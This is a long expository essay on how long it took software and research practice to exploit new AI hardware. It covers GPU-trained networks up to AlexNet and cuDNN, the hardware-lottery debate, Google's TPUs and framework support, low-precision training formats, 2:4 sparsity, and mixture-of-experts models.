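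In March 2010, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues at Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland trained plain neural networks on MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 handwritten digits (*Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*). Many researchers believed that backpropagation, the standard training method, did not work for plain networks with many layers, because the error signal it passes backwards usually fades from layer to layer. Cireşan and colleagues suspected that such networks only needed more training time.

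"Deep, Big, Simple Neural Nets for Handwritten Digit Recognition" (2010) reported training networks on a graphics processor, the GTX 280. The largest had 12 million weights and trained for 114.5 hours. The same run would have taken around six months on a CPU, which was about 40 times slower. The network misclassified 0.35% of the test digits, compared with 0.39% for the best previous result. The paper concluded that progress in hardware might matter more than progress in algorithms.

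Early GPU code for convolutional networks, such as Scherer and Behnke's, fixed parts of the network's design to suit the chip. The Swiss group of Cireşan, Meier and colleagues removed that limit in a February 2011 preprint, *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, which also appeared as a conference paper, *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification*. Their code let the user change the image size, the filters, the number of layers and the connections between them. The newer GTX 480 had a large cache that did much of the data arrangement automatically, and the same program ran two to three times faster on it than on a GTX 285. For the largest networks, one pass through the training data took 35 minutes on a GPU and more than 35 hours on a CPU.

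| Work | GPU | Compared with | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and Jung, 2004 | Radeon 9700 Pro | Unnamed CPU | 20 (running only) |
| Steinkraus and colleagues, 2005 | GeForce 6800 Ultra | Pentium 4, basic code | up to 3.3 |
| Chellapilla and colleagues, 2006 | Card programmed with pixel shaders | CPU, ordinary method | 3.1–4.1 |
| Raina and colleagues, 2009 | GTX 280 | Two cores, tuned library | 12–72 |
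| Scherer and Behnke, 2009 | GTX 285 | One core, compiler-optimised code | 95–115 |
| Cireşan and colleagues, 2010 | GTX 280 | CPU | 40 |
| Cireşan and colleagues, 2011 | GTX 480 and 580 | CPU, compiler-optimised code | 10–60 |

The last column is a poor guide to how fast GPUs were improving because the comparisons differ so much. Scherer and Behnke's CPU had four cores, but their program used only one. By a rough estimate, that CPU had a peak speed of about 94 billion operations per second, compared with 1,063 billion for their card, so a well-tuned CPU program should have been about eleven times slower, not a hundred. In 2014 NVIDIA's *Accelerate Machine Learning with the cuDNN Deep Neural Network Library* advertised a speedup of "more than 10x" for a server card over an Intel CPU, and NVIDIA had an incentive to quote a large number. The true speedup by 2009 seems more likely to have been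 around ten to twenty times than a hundred, which is still much more than the 1.5 times of 2005.

### AlexNet

Work on AlexNet began at the University of Toronto in 2011. Krizhevsky, a graduate student, had already written CUDA code for convolutional networks and used it on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs. According to the Computer History Museum's *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, his fellow student Ilya Sutskever persuaded him to try ImageNet, a far larger collection of labelled photographs. Krizhevsky extended his code to run on several GPUs and spent about a year adjusting the network on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house.

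*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012, reprinted with new notes in 2017) describes a network with 60 million weights in eight layers. Training took about 90 passes through 1.2 million images, which lasted five to six days on two GTX 580 cards with 3 GB of memory each. The network did not fit on one card, so each card held half of each layer's units, and the cards exchanged results only at certain layers to limit communication.

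The contest used 1,000 categories and counted an answer as wrong if the correct label was not among the program's five best guesses. AlexNet's error rate was 15.3%, and the runner-up's was 26.2%. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on a larger set of images. A single network had an error rate of 18.2%, which would also have won.

### A library for everyone else

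The victory did not produce convenient tools straight away. Krizhevsky published his code, and frameworks such as Caffe and Torch included hand-tuned GPU kernels. By the 2014 contest most entrants used GPUs. But each framework's developers had to retune their kernels for every new chip design, duplicating one another's work.

In September 2014 NVIDIA released cuDNN, a standalone library of neural network operations. In *cuDNN*, Chetlur, Woolley and colleagues (2014) set out to do for neural networks what BLAS had done for matrix calculations. They turned convolutions into matrix multiplications, as Chellapilla, Puri and Simard had in 2006. Storing the full matrix takes a lot of memory, so they built each piece in on-chip memory as the card needed it.

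cuDNN made Caffe 36% faster on a standard network. It was not always faster than Krizhevsky's newer code, running at between 0.8 and 2.25 times its speed, with the largest gains when the card processed few images at a time. The main benefit was that users no longer had to retune anything. When Chetlur and colleagues moved the library from a Tesla K40 to a GTX 980, peak throughput rose by only 15%, but the speed of the convolutions rose by 47% to 85%. InfoQ's *Nvidia Introduces cuDNN, a CUDA-based library for Deep Neural Networks* (2014) noted that most people would use it through Caffe or Torch without ever calling it themselves.

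Even then, cuDNN reached only 23% to 35% of the K40's peak performance and 30% to 51% of the GTX 980's. Three months later, *Fast Convolutional Nets With fbfft* (2014) described a Facebook implementation that used a different method, the fast Fourier transform, and significantly outperformed cuDNN on a wide range of problem sizes.

### How long was the lag?

The length of the lag depends on when the hardware counts as available and which end date is used. The Radeon 9700 Pro, the card that Oh and Jung used, went on sale in August 2002 and is a reasonable starting point for programmable GPUs. CUDA dates from November 2006. The GTX 580, which was fast enough for ImageNet, appeared in November 2010, although the 3 GB version came later. The MNIST record, AlexNet's win and the release of cuDNN all seem reasonable end dates.

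| Start date | MNIST record (March 2010) | AlexNet (October 2012) | cuDNN (September 2014) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmable GPUs (August 2002) | 7.6 years | 10.2 years | 12.1 years |
| CUDA (November 2006) | 3.3 years | 5.9 years | 7.8 years |
| GPUs fast enough for ImageNet (November 2010) | Record came 8 months earlier | 1.9 years | 3.8 years |

With AlexNet as the end point, the lag is two to ten years, depending on the starting point. The two-year figure is probably the most useful to a forecaster, because it starts when the hardware could do the job. It also relies most on judgement. Someone using GTX 280s, on sale from June 2008, could arguably have trained a similar network by splitting it over more cards and waiting longer. If that counts as fast enough, the lag grows to 4.3 years.

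### What set the date of 2012

A lack of suitable programming tools explains why little happened before 2007, but not the delay over the next five years. By 2009 at least two groups had trained networks in CUDA with large gains, and by February 2011 the Swiss group had flexible code for convolutional networks.

The chips limited progress less than the historical record suggests. Cireşan and colleagues' networks ran two to three times faster on the GTX 480 than on the GTX 285, and the GTX 580 was slightly faster still. On 2009 cards, AlexNet's training run of five to six days would have taken perhaps two to three weeks. Memory was a tighter limit, since a GTX 285 had a third as much as each of Krizhevsky's cards. But Krizhevsky and colleagues also trained a network on a single card, with half as many filters in each convolutional layer, and its error rate was only 1.2 percentage points higher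 than AlexNet's. A smaller network in 2009 would probably still have beaten the best rivals of 2012.

Slower chips would have delayed development more than the final training run. Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting the network, and the same experiments on cards two or three times slower would have taken two or three years.

The shortage of labelled images was a firmer limit. The ImageNet images became available in 2009, and the contest based on them started in 2010. Until then, most labelled image sets had only tens of thousands of pictures. A network with 60 million weights can memorise a set that small, a failure known as overfitting. GPU-trained networks set records on small sets, but the improvements were too slight to impress many people.

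| Data set | Best previous error | GPU-trained network | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.39% | 0.35% | 10% |
| NORB toys | 2.87% | 2.53% | 12% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 20.40% | 19.51% | 4% |
| ImageNet, 2010 test | 25.7% | 17.0% | 34% |

The comparison is imperfect because AlexNet used better training techniques than the Swiss networks in the first three rows. Still, in 2017 Krizhevsky and colleagues called the data set the "essential missing ingredient". Speech recognition also fits this account. Geoffrey Hinton, who supervised the AlexNet project, used CUDA to train a speech network in 2009, and the quality of the results surprised him. That year he told an audience of about a thousand machine-learning researchers to buy NVIDIA cards. One laboratory's experience is only weak evidence that other fields moved earlier when they had suitable data.

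The training techniques came last. AlexNet's units applied the function max(0, x) to their sums instead of the traditional smooth curve. In a smaller test network, this cut the number of passes through the training data needed to reach a given error by a factor of six. Krizhevsky and colleagues thought they could not have experimented with networks as large as AlexNet without this change. Vinod Nair and Hinton had published work on such units in 2010.

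To limit overfitting, the team cropped and mirrored the images, which multiplied the number of training examples by 2,048. They also used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in certain layers at each training step so that no unit can depend on particular others. Hinton's group posted its first paper on dropout in July 2012, about three months before the contest results.

It is impossible to tell whether AlexNet needed dropout to win, because its margin over the runner-up was large and Krizhevsky and colleagues give no error rate for a version without it. Dropout was the last piece to arrive by date, but it came from the same laboratory, and a team struggling with overfitting in large networks was likely to find some remedy. Its late date may therefore reflect how late the work on large networks began.

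The remaining explanation for the lag is other researchers' disbelief in neural networks, which kept the number of people trying them very small. SVMs won the ImageNet contest in 2010 and 2011, and AlexNet was the first entry based on a deep neural network. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that a leading vision conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, on the grounds that neural networks gave no insight into how to design a vision system. According to the University of Toronto's *Neural net behind Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize to be preserved*, very few machine-learning researchers used neural networks before AlexNet.

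Most plausibly, the data set determined the earliest possible date for a result like AlexNet's, around 2010, and scepticism accounts for most of the remaining two years. By early 2011 the images, the cards and flexible GPU code all existed, and a team that believed in the approach could probably have entered that year's contest with a good chance of winning. A software lag measured from CUDA to AlexNet therefore includes about three years of waiting for data and perhaps two of waiting for someone to try.

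### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) generalizes from this history in *The Hardware Lottery*, her term for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the hardware and software of the day, not because it is better than the alternatives. Unsuitable hardware alone can also make a good idea look like a bad one, since a breakthrough needs many things to go right at once.

Hooker's "The Hardware Lottery" uses neural networks as its main example of a good idea held back by unsuitable hardware. The main parts of modern networks existed by 1989, when LeCun combined convolutional networks with backpropagation, yet most researchers took decades to accept them. Hooker blames CPUs, which pass data through a narrow channel to memory and so handle large matrix multiplications badly. Engineers built special chips for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s, but these failed because they lacked shared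 software and a consumer market that could pay for repeated redesigns. General-purpose CPUs also improved so quickly and predictably that a specialised chip soon lost its advantage.

Hooker describes the GPU as a fluke, a product for games that happened to suit neural networks. She also thinks programming languages helped rule-based AI stay popular for so long. Until the mid-1990s, most AI researchers learned Lisp and Prolog, which were good at logical rules but awkward for neural networks.

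She warns that today's chips, designed around matrix multiplication, make mainstream methods cheaper to run and unusual ones relatively more expensive. She cites capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to fix known weaknesses of convolutional networks. Their unusual operations run reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and TPUs.

On the opposing view, hardware shapes methods, but the outcome is not a matter of luck. In this account, brains and neural networks apply the same general principles: a flexible structure and large amounts of data and computation. Successful methods adapt those principles to a particular kind of machine. The design of GPUs is not arbitrary either. On modern chips, moving data takes much more time and energy than arithmetic, so any fast chip will favour large, dense calculations that do a lot of work on each number they load. A different physical substrate,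 such as the brain, which runs on 10 to 20 watts, favours sparse connections and slow signals, so learning systems built for it will look different but do much the same job.

The history of GPUs partly supports each side. Steinkraus and colleagues chose neural networks in 2005 partly because their memory needs suited a gaming card, and set SVMs aside because theirs did not. This choice, made seven years before AlexNet, was close to a lottery draw because it had nothing to do with which method recognised images better. The timing also depended on gamers, whose purchases paid for chips that the neural network market could never have supported.

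Neural networks seem to have beaten strong competition in 2012. SVMs had received years of attention, ran acceptably on ordinary CPUs and had won the first two contests, but they lost by eleven percentage points. Neural networks also suited graphics processors partly because people adapted each to the other. Researchers merged layers to save memory, split networks between cards and rewrote convolutions as matrix multiplications, while NVIDIA made its chips easier to program for purposes other than graphics.

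The record therefore supports Hooker's argument about when neural networks succeeded better than her argument about whether they succeeded on merit. It cannot settle the question of merit, because nobody knows how accurate SVMs or some forgotten alternative would have become with the same years of work on GPUs. Hooker concedes that it is hard to work out whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

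## TPUs, low-precision arithmetic and sparsity support

Neural networks came to run on GPUs partly by accident, but from 2013 engineers designed hardware specifically for them. Google built a separate chip, the TPU, while NVIDIA added circuits to its GPUs for multiplying shorter numbers and, later, for skipping multiplications by zero. Developers used each shorter number format in serious training runs within about two years of the chips that supported it. Google's own programs ran on the TPU from the start, but many functions in PyTorch, the most popular machine-learning framework among researchers, still failed on TPUs eight years later. NVIDIA has sold GPUs with the zero-skipping circuits since 2020, but few people use those circuits.

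### Google's first TPU

Google had been discussing special chips for its data centres since 2006, but few programs could have used them, and those could run almost free on spare servers. The case for a chip became stronger in 2013, according to Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017) in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*. Google projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the speech-recognition networks would force it to double its data centres. It then designed, tested, built and installed a custom chip in 15 months, and the chip has run in its data centres since 2015. The chip could only run networks that were already trained, and Google bought GPUs for training.

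The core of the chip is a systolic array, a grid of 256 by 256 small arithmetic units that each hold one weight. Inputs enter from the left and move one unit to the right on every clock tick, while partial sums move down the columns. For example, a column of two units with weights w₁ and w₂ computes x₁w₁ + x₂w₂. On the first tick, x₁ enters the upper unit, which multiplies it by w₁ and sends the result down. On the second tick, x₂ enters the lower unit, which adds x₂w₂ to the result from above, and the sum leaves the column. By then x₁ has moved to the next column, where another unit multiplies it by a different weight.

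The chip reads each input from its large on-chip memory once and uses it 256 times, which saves a lot of power. Its 65,536 units run at 700 MHz, giving a peak throughput of about 92 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second.

On Google's own workload the chip was on average 15 to 30 times faster than a contemporary Intel server CPU or NVIDIA's K80 GPU, but it ran far below its peak speed. To keep the grid busy, a program had to perform about 1,350 multiply-and-add steps for each byte of weights it read from the chip's main memory. The simple fully connected networks that made up 61% of the work performed 168 to 200, so memory bandwidth held them to about 12% to 15% of peak. Recurrent networks, 29% of the work, performed 64 to 96, which limited them to 5% to 7%. Only the convolutional networks, 5% of the work, could fill the grid, even though Google knew exactly which programs the chip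 would run. Jouppi and colleagues estimated that giving the TPU the K80's memory would have tripled the speed it achieved.

### Inside Google and outside it

Designing the chip and the software in one firm probably shortened the lag inside Google. The chip plugged into existing servers as a GPU does, and its software had to be compatible with what Google used for CPUs and GPUs so that teams could move their programs quickly. The networks were typically 100 to 1,500 lines of code in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework. A driver translated them into TPU instructions the first time they ran and saved the result. The six programs that Jouppi and colleagues timed represented 95% of the neural-network work in Google's data centres at the time, so the interval from installation to wide use must have been short.

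That speed came partly from the 15 months the software teams had to prepare before installation. The job was also easier than the one AlexNet's developers faced, because Google already had working networks and only needed to run them more cheaply.

Outsiders waited much longer.

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| Google installs the first TPUs | 2015 |
| Google releases TensorFlow to the public | November 2015 |
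| Google releases XLA, a compiler that translates TensorFlow programs for TPUs and other chips | Early 2017 |
| Google publishes the paper on the first TPU | April 2017 |
| Google announces the second TPU, the first that can train networks | May 2017 |
| Outside customers can rent TPUs | February 2018 |
| Google researchers release JAX, a framework built on XLA | 2018 |
| PyTorch support for TPUs leaves its trial phase | 2020 |
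| Google starts a project, TorchTPU, to make PyTorch run well on TPUs | By late 2025 |

Official PyTorch support for TPUs came about two and a half years after researchers could first rent the chips for training. The last row suggests that Google still considered that support unfinished nearly eight years after the chips became available to rent.

### What failed when code moved

Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023), in *The Grand Illusion*, measured how much of this software worked. They tested individual functions instead of whole models, because popular models get the most tuning and would hide the gaps that a researcher with an unusual idea runs into. For each of three frameworks, they took the 20 most-used functions and 50 more spread evenly from common to rare. Removing duplicates and functions they could not test left about 65 per framework. They ran each framework's own tests for those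 functions separately on an NVIDIA T4 GPU and a third-generation TPU.

| Framework | Functions that failed fully or partly on the GPU | Functions that failed fully or partly on the TPU | Working functions slower on the TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% | 96% |
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% | 100% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% | 8% |

Even among PyTorch's 20 most-used functions, 46% failed on the TPU. Over 60% of the failures in TensorFlow and JAX happened because no kernel existed for that operation on that chip, or for that type of input. In PyTorch, more than 30% of failures came from number formats that the device did not support.

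The slowdowns in these tests are larger than they would be in practice. More than four-fifths of the PyTorch functions ran over ten times slower on the TPU, and the sorting function argsort took 948 milliseconds instead of 0.16. But the tests were tiny programs, and XLA has to recompile a program whenever the size of its inputs changes, which can take much longer than a small calculation. A training run compiles once and then repeats the same step for weeks, so, as Mince and colleagues acknowledge, their timings may not match ordinary training. The failures are harder to discount, although PyTorch 1.12 was already about a year old when the study appeared, and later versions may do better.

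JAX, by comparison, worked almost everywhere. Google's engineers designed it around XLA, which can target both GPUs and TPUs. PyTorch was developed on NVIDIA GPUs, and its TPU support came later, in a separate library. Designing software and chip together seems to have helped mainly the people who were willing to adopt the new framework.

Newer hardware did not fix the gaps either. When Mince and colleagues moved from the T4 to an A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020, the share of functions that worked changed by no more than about a percentage point. Only 28% of the PyTorch functions and 9% of the TensorFlow functions ran at least 1.5 times faster. Some of these tests were probably too small to use the larger chip fully, but most functions gained little speed from it without extra work.

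### Why shorter numbers are faster

Accelerators mostly use floating-point numbers, a binary version of scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, a few exponent bits set the scale, and the mantissa bits hold the digits. To multiply two numbers, a circuit adds their exponents and multiplies every mantissa bit of one by every mantissa bit of the other. The circuitry therefore grows roughly with the square of the mantissa's length, including a leading 1 that the format doesn't store.

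| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | One-bit products per multiplication | Largest value | Smallest value above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 8 | 23 | 576 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ |
| 16-bit (FP16) | 5 | 10 | 121 | 65,504 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 16-bit (bfloat16) | 8 | 7 | 64 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 9.2 × 10⁻⁴¹ |
| 8-bit (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 9 | 57,344 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 8-bit (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 16 | 448 | 0.002 |
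| 4-bit (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 0.5 |

Low-precision multipliers are smaller, so chip makers can fit more of them into the same area and power budget. Shorter numbers also take up fewer bytes, so the same memory bandwidth delivers more of them per second. Halving the length of the numbers usually only doubles peak throughput, because other parts of the chip don't shrink as fast as the multipliers.

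Lower precision narrows the range of numbers a format can represent and makes rounding coarser. Training computes a gradient for each weight, which measures how much the loss (the network's measured error) would change if the weight changed slightly. Many gradients are tiny, and FP16 rounds a gradient of 10⁻⁸ to zero, so the weight stops changing. Rounding can also erase corrections to the weights. Near 1, FP16 values lie about 0.001 apart, so adding 0.0003 to a weight of 1 gives 1 again. After a thousand such corrections, the weight is still 1 when it should be 1.3.

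*Mixed Precision Training* (Narang, Diamos and colleagues, 2017) describes the three standard remedies. The program keeps a 32-bit master copy of every weight, adds the corrections to that copy and rounds it to 16 bits only for the multiplications. It also accumulates sums of 16-bit products in 32 bits. The third remedy, loss scaling, multiplies the loss by a large constant before computing gradients, so every gradient grows by the same factor. With a factor of 65,536, the gradient of 10⁻⁸ becomes 0.0007, which FP16 can hold. The program then divides by the same factor before it updates the master copy.

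No single loss-scaling factor suits every network. In a demonstration in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), every gradient in a network's first layer rounded to zero without scaling, and more than a third still did with a factor of 65,536. PyTorch therefore raises the factor while training goes well and lowers it when a number overflows. Google's training TPUs used the bfloat16 format, which avoids the problem by keeping the exponent range of 32-bit numbers, though it rounds more coarsely.

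### Sixteen, eight and four bits

NVIDIA introduced tensor cores with its Volta generation, announced in May 2017. These cores multiplied 16-bit matrices and could add up the results in 32 bits, as the new method required. Narang and colleagues, from NVIDIA and the Chinese company Baidu, published their results in October 2017, about when customers were receiving the chips. They matched 32-bit accuracy without changing any training settings. By this measure, the lag was close to zero, because NVIDIA had helped write the software in advance. Ordinary users waited longer. NVIDIA released an add-on called Apex that handled the conversions, and *Dive into Big Model Training* (2022) notes that the developers of PyTorch later built it into the main library. This happened in mid-2020, three years after the chip's announcement.

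Research on 8-bit training started long before chips supported it. *Training Deep Neural Networks with 8-bit Floating Point Numbers* (2018) proposed a format with five exponent bits and two mantissa bits, with 16-bit numbers for the sums and weight updates. In September 2022, shortly before NVIDIA's H100 reached customers, *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues) proposed two standard formats on behalf of NVIDIA, Arm and Intel: E5M2, which has a wider range, and E4M3, which has finer rounding. The paper reported matching 16-bit results on language models with up to 175 billion parameters. The H100 was the first NVIDIA chip with 8-bit floating-point circuits, so these runs had to simulate 8-bit arithmetic on older hardware.

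Developers took longer to trust 8-bit training for their largest models. *FP8-LM* (2023) identified the narrow range of the 8-bit formats, especially E4M3, as the main difficulty with large models. In November 2023 the start-up Inflection AI announced that it had trained its Inflection-2 model in 8-bit mixed precision on 5,000 H100s, but it did not publish its method. The first well-documented 8-bit run at the frontier was DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in December 2024. By September 2025, NVIDIA's researchers were describing 8-bit training as widely adopted.

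A four-bit floating-point number can have only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Values therefore have to be divided by a scale before they are rounded. In NVIDIA's version, NVFP4, each block of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale, and the whole matrix shares a 32-bit one. If the largest number in a block is 0.012, the scale is 0.002, so that 0.012 becomes 6. A neighbour of 0.0031 becomes 1.55, rounds to 1.5 and comes back as 0.0030. But if the block also contains 0.12, the scale has to be 0.02, and 0.0031 becomes 0.155, which rounds to zero.

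*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), from NVIDIA, combines four techniques for training with 4-bit numbers. Before the multiplication that computes weight gradients, the method applies a random Hadamard transform, which spreads each outlier over 16 values and cancels out in the product. It rounds gradients randomly so that they are correct on average; for example, 0.2 becomes 0.5 two times in five and 0 otherwise. It scales weights in square blocks so that they round the same way in the backward pass, which uses them with rows and columns swapped. Finally, it keeps the most sensitive layers in 16 bits, since training diverged when every linear layer used 4-bit numbers.

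The team trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens this way, and an 8-bit model for comparison. The 4-bit model's loss stayed within 1% of the 8-bit model's for most of the run and ended slightly more than 1.5% higher. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model 62.62%. The 4-bit model did better on one set of school mathematics problems (92.3% against 89.1%) and worse on two coding tests, by about three points each.

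The team did not set out to measure speed, so the practical gain is uncertain. Blackwell's peak throughput is twice as high in 4 bits as in 8, but the run kept 16% of its linear layers in 16 bits, which is half as fast as 8. If every linear layer requires the same amount of arithmetic, these layers take 0.84 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 2, or 0.74, of the time they would take entirely in 8 bits. This is a speedup of about 1.35, not counting attention, which stayed in higher precision, or the time the fixes take. Keeping the sensitive layers in 8 bits instead of 16 would raise the speedup to about 1.7.

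| Format | First NVIDIA chip with fast circuits for it | In customers' hands | First documented training run | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | V100 | Autumn 2017 | October 2017, many standard networks | About zero |
| 8-bit | H100 | Autumn 2022 | December 2024, DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) | About 26 months |
| 4-bit | B200 | End of 2024 | September 2025, 12-billion-parameter model | About 9 months |

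The end dates in the table do not all meet the same standard. For 4 bits, a test comparable to DeepSeek-V3 would be a frontier model trained in that format. NVIDIA announced in December 2025 that the larger models of its Nemotron 3 family use NVFP4 training, but in October 2026 *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) still left open whether its conclusions, drawn from medium-scale models, would hold for larger production runs. The 8-bit lag would shrink to about a year if Inflection-2 counted. In all three cases, someone had matched the older format's accuracy in experiments before the chip shipped or within a year of it. The rest of the delay looks like caution, since a developer about to spend tens of millions of dollars on one run has good reason to let others find the problems first.

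Delaying the move to lower precision now means missing a larger speedup, though. According to Tom's Hardware, NVIDIA's newest GPU, Rubin, peaks at 4,000 trillion operations per second in 16 bits and 35,000 trillion in 4-bit training. Moving from the B200 to Rubin would speed up a 16-bit program by less than a factor of two and a 4-bit program by almost a factor of four.

### Two out of every four

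Many weights in trained networks are close to zero, and researchers have long known that they can delete most of a network's weights. One network kept its accuracy with only a thirteenth of its weights. But the smaller networks ran no faster on GPUs, because the remaining weights were scattered, so the chip had to look up the position of each one and fetch memory in irregular pieces.

NVIDIA's A100 (2020) added hardware support for sparse weights (Mishra, Albericio Latorre and colleagues, 2021). To use it, at least two of every four neighbouring weights must be zero. The group (0.9, −0.1, 0.05, −0.7) becomes (0.9, 0, 0, −0.7), and the chip stores only 0.9 and −0.7, with two bits each for their positions. This shrinks four 16-bit weights from 64 bits to 36. Because every group is the same size, the chip can easily find where the next one starts. The tensor core uses the positions to pick the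 matching numbers from the other matrix and skips the rest. This halves the number of multiplications, so the A100's advertised 16-bit peak doubles from 312 trillion to 624 trillion operations per second.

Real programs gained less. On layers from BERT-Large, a 2018 language model, NVIDIA measured speedups of 1.3 to 1.6 times. The dense version, which keeps all its weights, reached 58% to 68% of its peak speed, and the sparse version reached 39% to 54% of its own. The speedup also requires large matrices. Lee, Hwang and Rajbhandari (2026) found in *SpenseGPT* that on a B200, the sparse kernel could be slower than the dense one when the program processed few tokens at once.

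Mishra and colleagues restored accuracy by training the network normally, deleting the two smallest weights in each group, and then repeating the whole training run with the deleted weights fixed at zero. This worked for a wide range of networks without new settings. But it doubled the training cost, which is tolerable for an image classifier but not for a language model that costs millions of dollars to train once.

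Researchers therefore looked for ways to prune a finished model in one step. SparseGPT (2023) works through each layer column by column. When it deletes a weight, it adjusts the weights in columns it has not yet processed to keep the layer's output on a sample of text close to the original. Wanda (2023) skips this adjustment. It multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input and deletes the weights with the smallest products.

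Neither SparseGPT nor Wanda preserves accuracy on difficult tasks. Lee and colleagues pruned only the feed-forward layers of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and averaged its scores on four tests of mathematics, science, coding and following instructions. The average fell from 71.7 to 60.3 with SparseGPT and to 19.0 with Wanda. Their own method, which leaves a carefully chosen part of each matrix dense, scored 70.8 with a quarter of the feed-forward weights deleted. In June 2026, six years after the A100, they reported that it generated text up to 1.2 times faster on B200s. They believe this is the first time one-step pruning has produced a real speedup on such recent GPUs without hurting quality.

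The pattern is also awkward to use during training. *Compression Trinity* (2026) explains that the hardware requires the groups of four to lie along the dimension it sums over. The backward pass transposes the weight matrix, so the groups no longer lie along that dimension. As a result, 2:4 sparsity mostly speeds up trained models, while lower-precision numbers speed up training as well.

### Sparsity against one more halving of precision

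A user can speed up a model by removing half its weights or by using lower-precision numbers. Qin (2026), in *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?*, compared the two methods on three generations of GPU and found that lower precision worked better wherever a lower-precision format was available.

Pruning four weights to two 8-bit values takes 16 bits for the values and 4 bits for their positions, or 5 bits per original weight. For normally distributed random numbers, a dense 5-bit format, which takes the same space, has an error of 5.5%, compared with 36.4% for the sparse format. Storing the remaining values with more bits doesn't help, because the deleted numbers carry about 13% of the sum of squares, and the square root of 0.13 is 0.36. Each extra bit roughly halves the dense format's error, which would reach the sparse format's level only below 3 bits.

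In theory, a 16-bit sparse matrix and an 8-bit dense one are equally fast, but Qin measured the sparse version at 74% to 89% of the dense version's speed, with 5 to 16 times the error.

Sparsity can still help when a program already uses the shortest format its chip supports, which is 8 bits on the H100. Qin served an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one H100 with vLLM, a popular open-source program for running language models. The sparse versions came from Sparse Llama, which other researchers had pruned to the 2:4 pattern and retrained on 13 billion tokens.

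| Version | Peak relative to dense 16-bit | Reading prompts (thousand tokens per second) | Writing for 64 users (tokens per second) | School mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 16-bit | 1× | 41.4 | 6,424 | 59.6% |
| Sparse, 16-bit | 2× | 40.7 | 6,477 | 62.4% |
| Dense, 8-bit | 2× | 58.9 | 8,556 | 56.8% |
| Sparse, 8-bit | 4× | 74.6 | 9,914 | 61.2% |

The differences in score are within the noise. Moving to 8 bits made the model 1.3 to 1.4 times faster. Adding sparsity made the 8-bit version another 16% to 27% faster but did not speed up the 16-bit version. NVIDIA's own sparse library did better on the same chip. Red Hat (2024), whose engineers built the sparse 8-bit kernels for vLLM, had earlier reported about 20% more throughput from sparsity alone, which agrees fairly well with these results.

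Sparse models need retraining to be usable. After one-step pruning, the 8-bit model scored 2.8% in mathematics. Retraining on a billion tokens raised the score to 31%, and Sparse Llama, retrained on thirteen times as many tokens of different data, scored 63%. The two retrained models had almost the same perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, so checking perplexity alone would have missed the further gain in mathematics.

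### Whether newer chips keep it

NVIDIA has kept sparse circuits in every generation since the A100, and Lee and colleagues list AMD's GPUs and Meta's in-house chips among the others that support the 2:4 pattern. In 2026, however, the developers of vLLM and of LLM Compressor, its companion tool for shrinking models, removed 2:4 support. vLLM's *What is LLM Compressor?* attributes the removal to a "lack of hardware support and user interest". A lack of user interest is plausible. A lack of hardware support is an odd reason, given that NVIDIA sells chips with sparse circuits, but it may reflect a change in Blackwell. For 4-bit numbers, Blackwell keeps two of the four adjacent pairs in each group of eight weights, instead of any two weights in four.

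That change made existing work useless, which shows that software developers can have to start over when a chip maker changes the details of a feature. Qin found that converting Sparse Llama to pairs discards a third of its trained weights and ruins the model. A new model retrained on a billion tokens for the paired pattern scored 13% on the mathematics test, against 46% for the dense 4-bit model. The sparse kernels were 1.4 times faster, but nobody has published a model good enough to run on them.

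Rubin changes the feature again by applying the 2:4 pattern to attention scores while the model runs, according to NVIDIA. The GPU computes the scores, keeps two of every four as it loads them from on-chip memory, and does less work in the steps that follow. This addresses an obstacle on earlier GPUs, where Qin found that selecting and packing the scores took so long that the sparse calculation ran at about half the dense speed. NVIDIA claimed in August 2026 that most models need no retraining and that users can turn sparsity on with a single setting, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

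The accuracy claim needs independent tests. When Qin kept the two largest of every four scores, models often improved at finding facts in long documents but never at mathematics. Rubin's headline figure of 50,000 trillion operations per second already counts sparsity, so a user who leaves sparsity off is unlikely to come close to it.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Developers can skip most of the multiplications in a large model without the sparse circuits by using a mixture-of-experts design. Some layers of such a model contain many separate small networks, called experts. A small learned router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. In most layers of DeepSeek-V3, the router picks 8 of 256 experts, and the model uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token.

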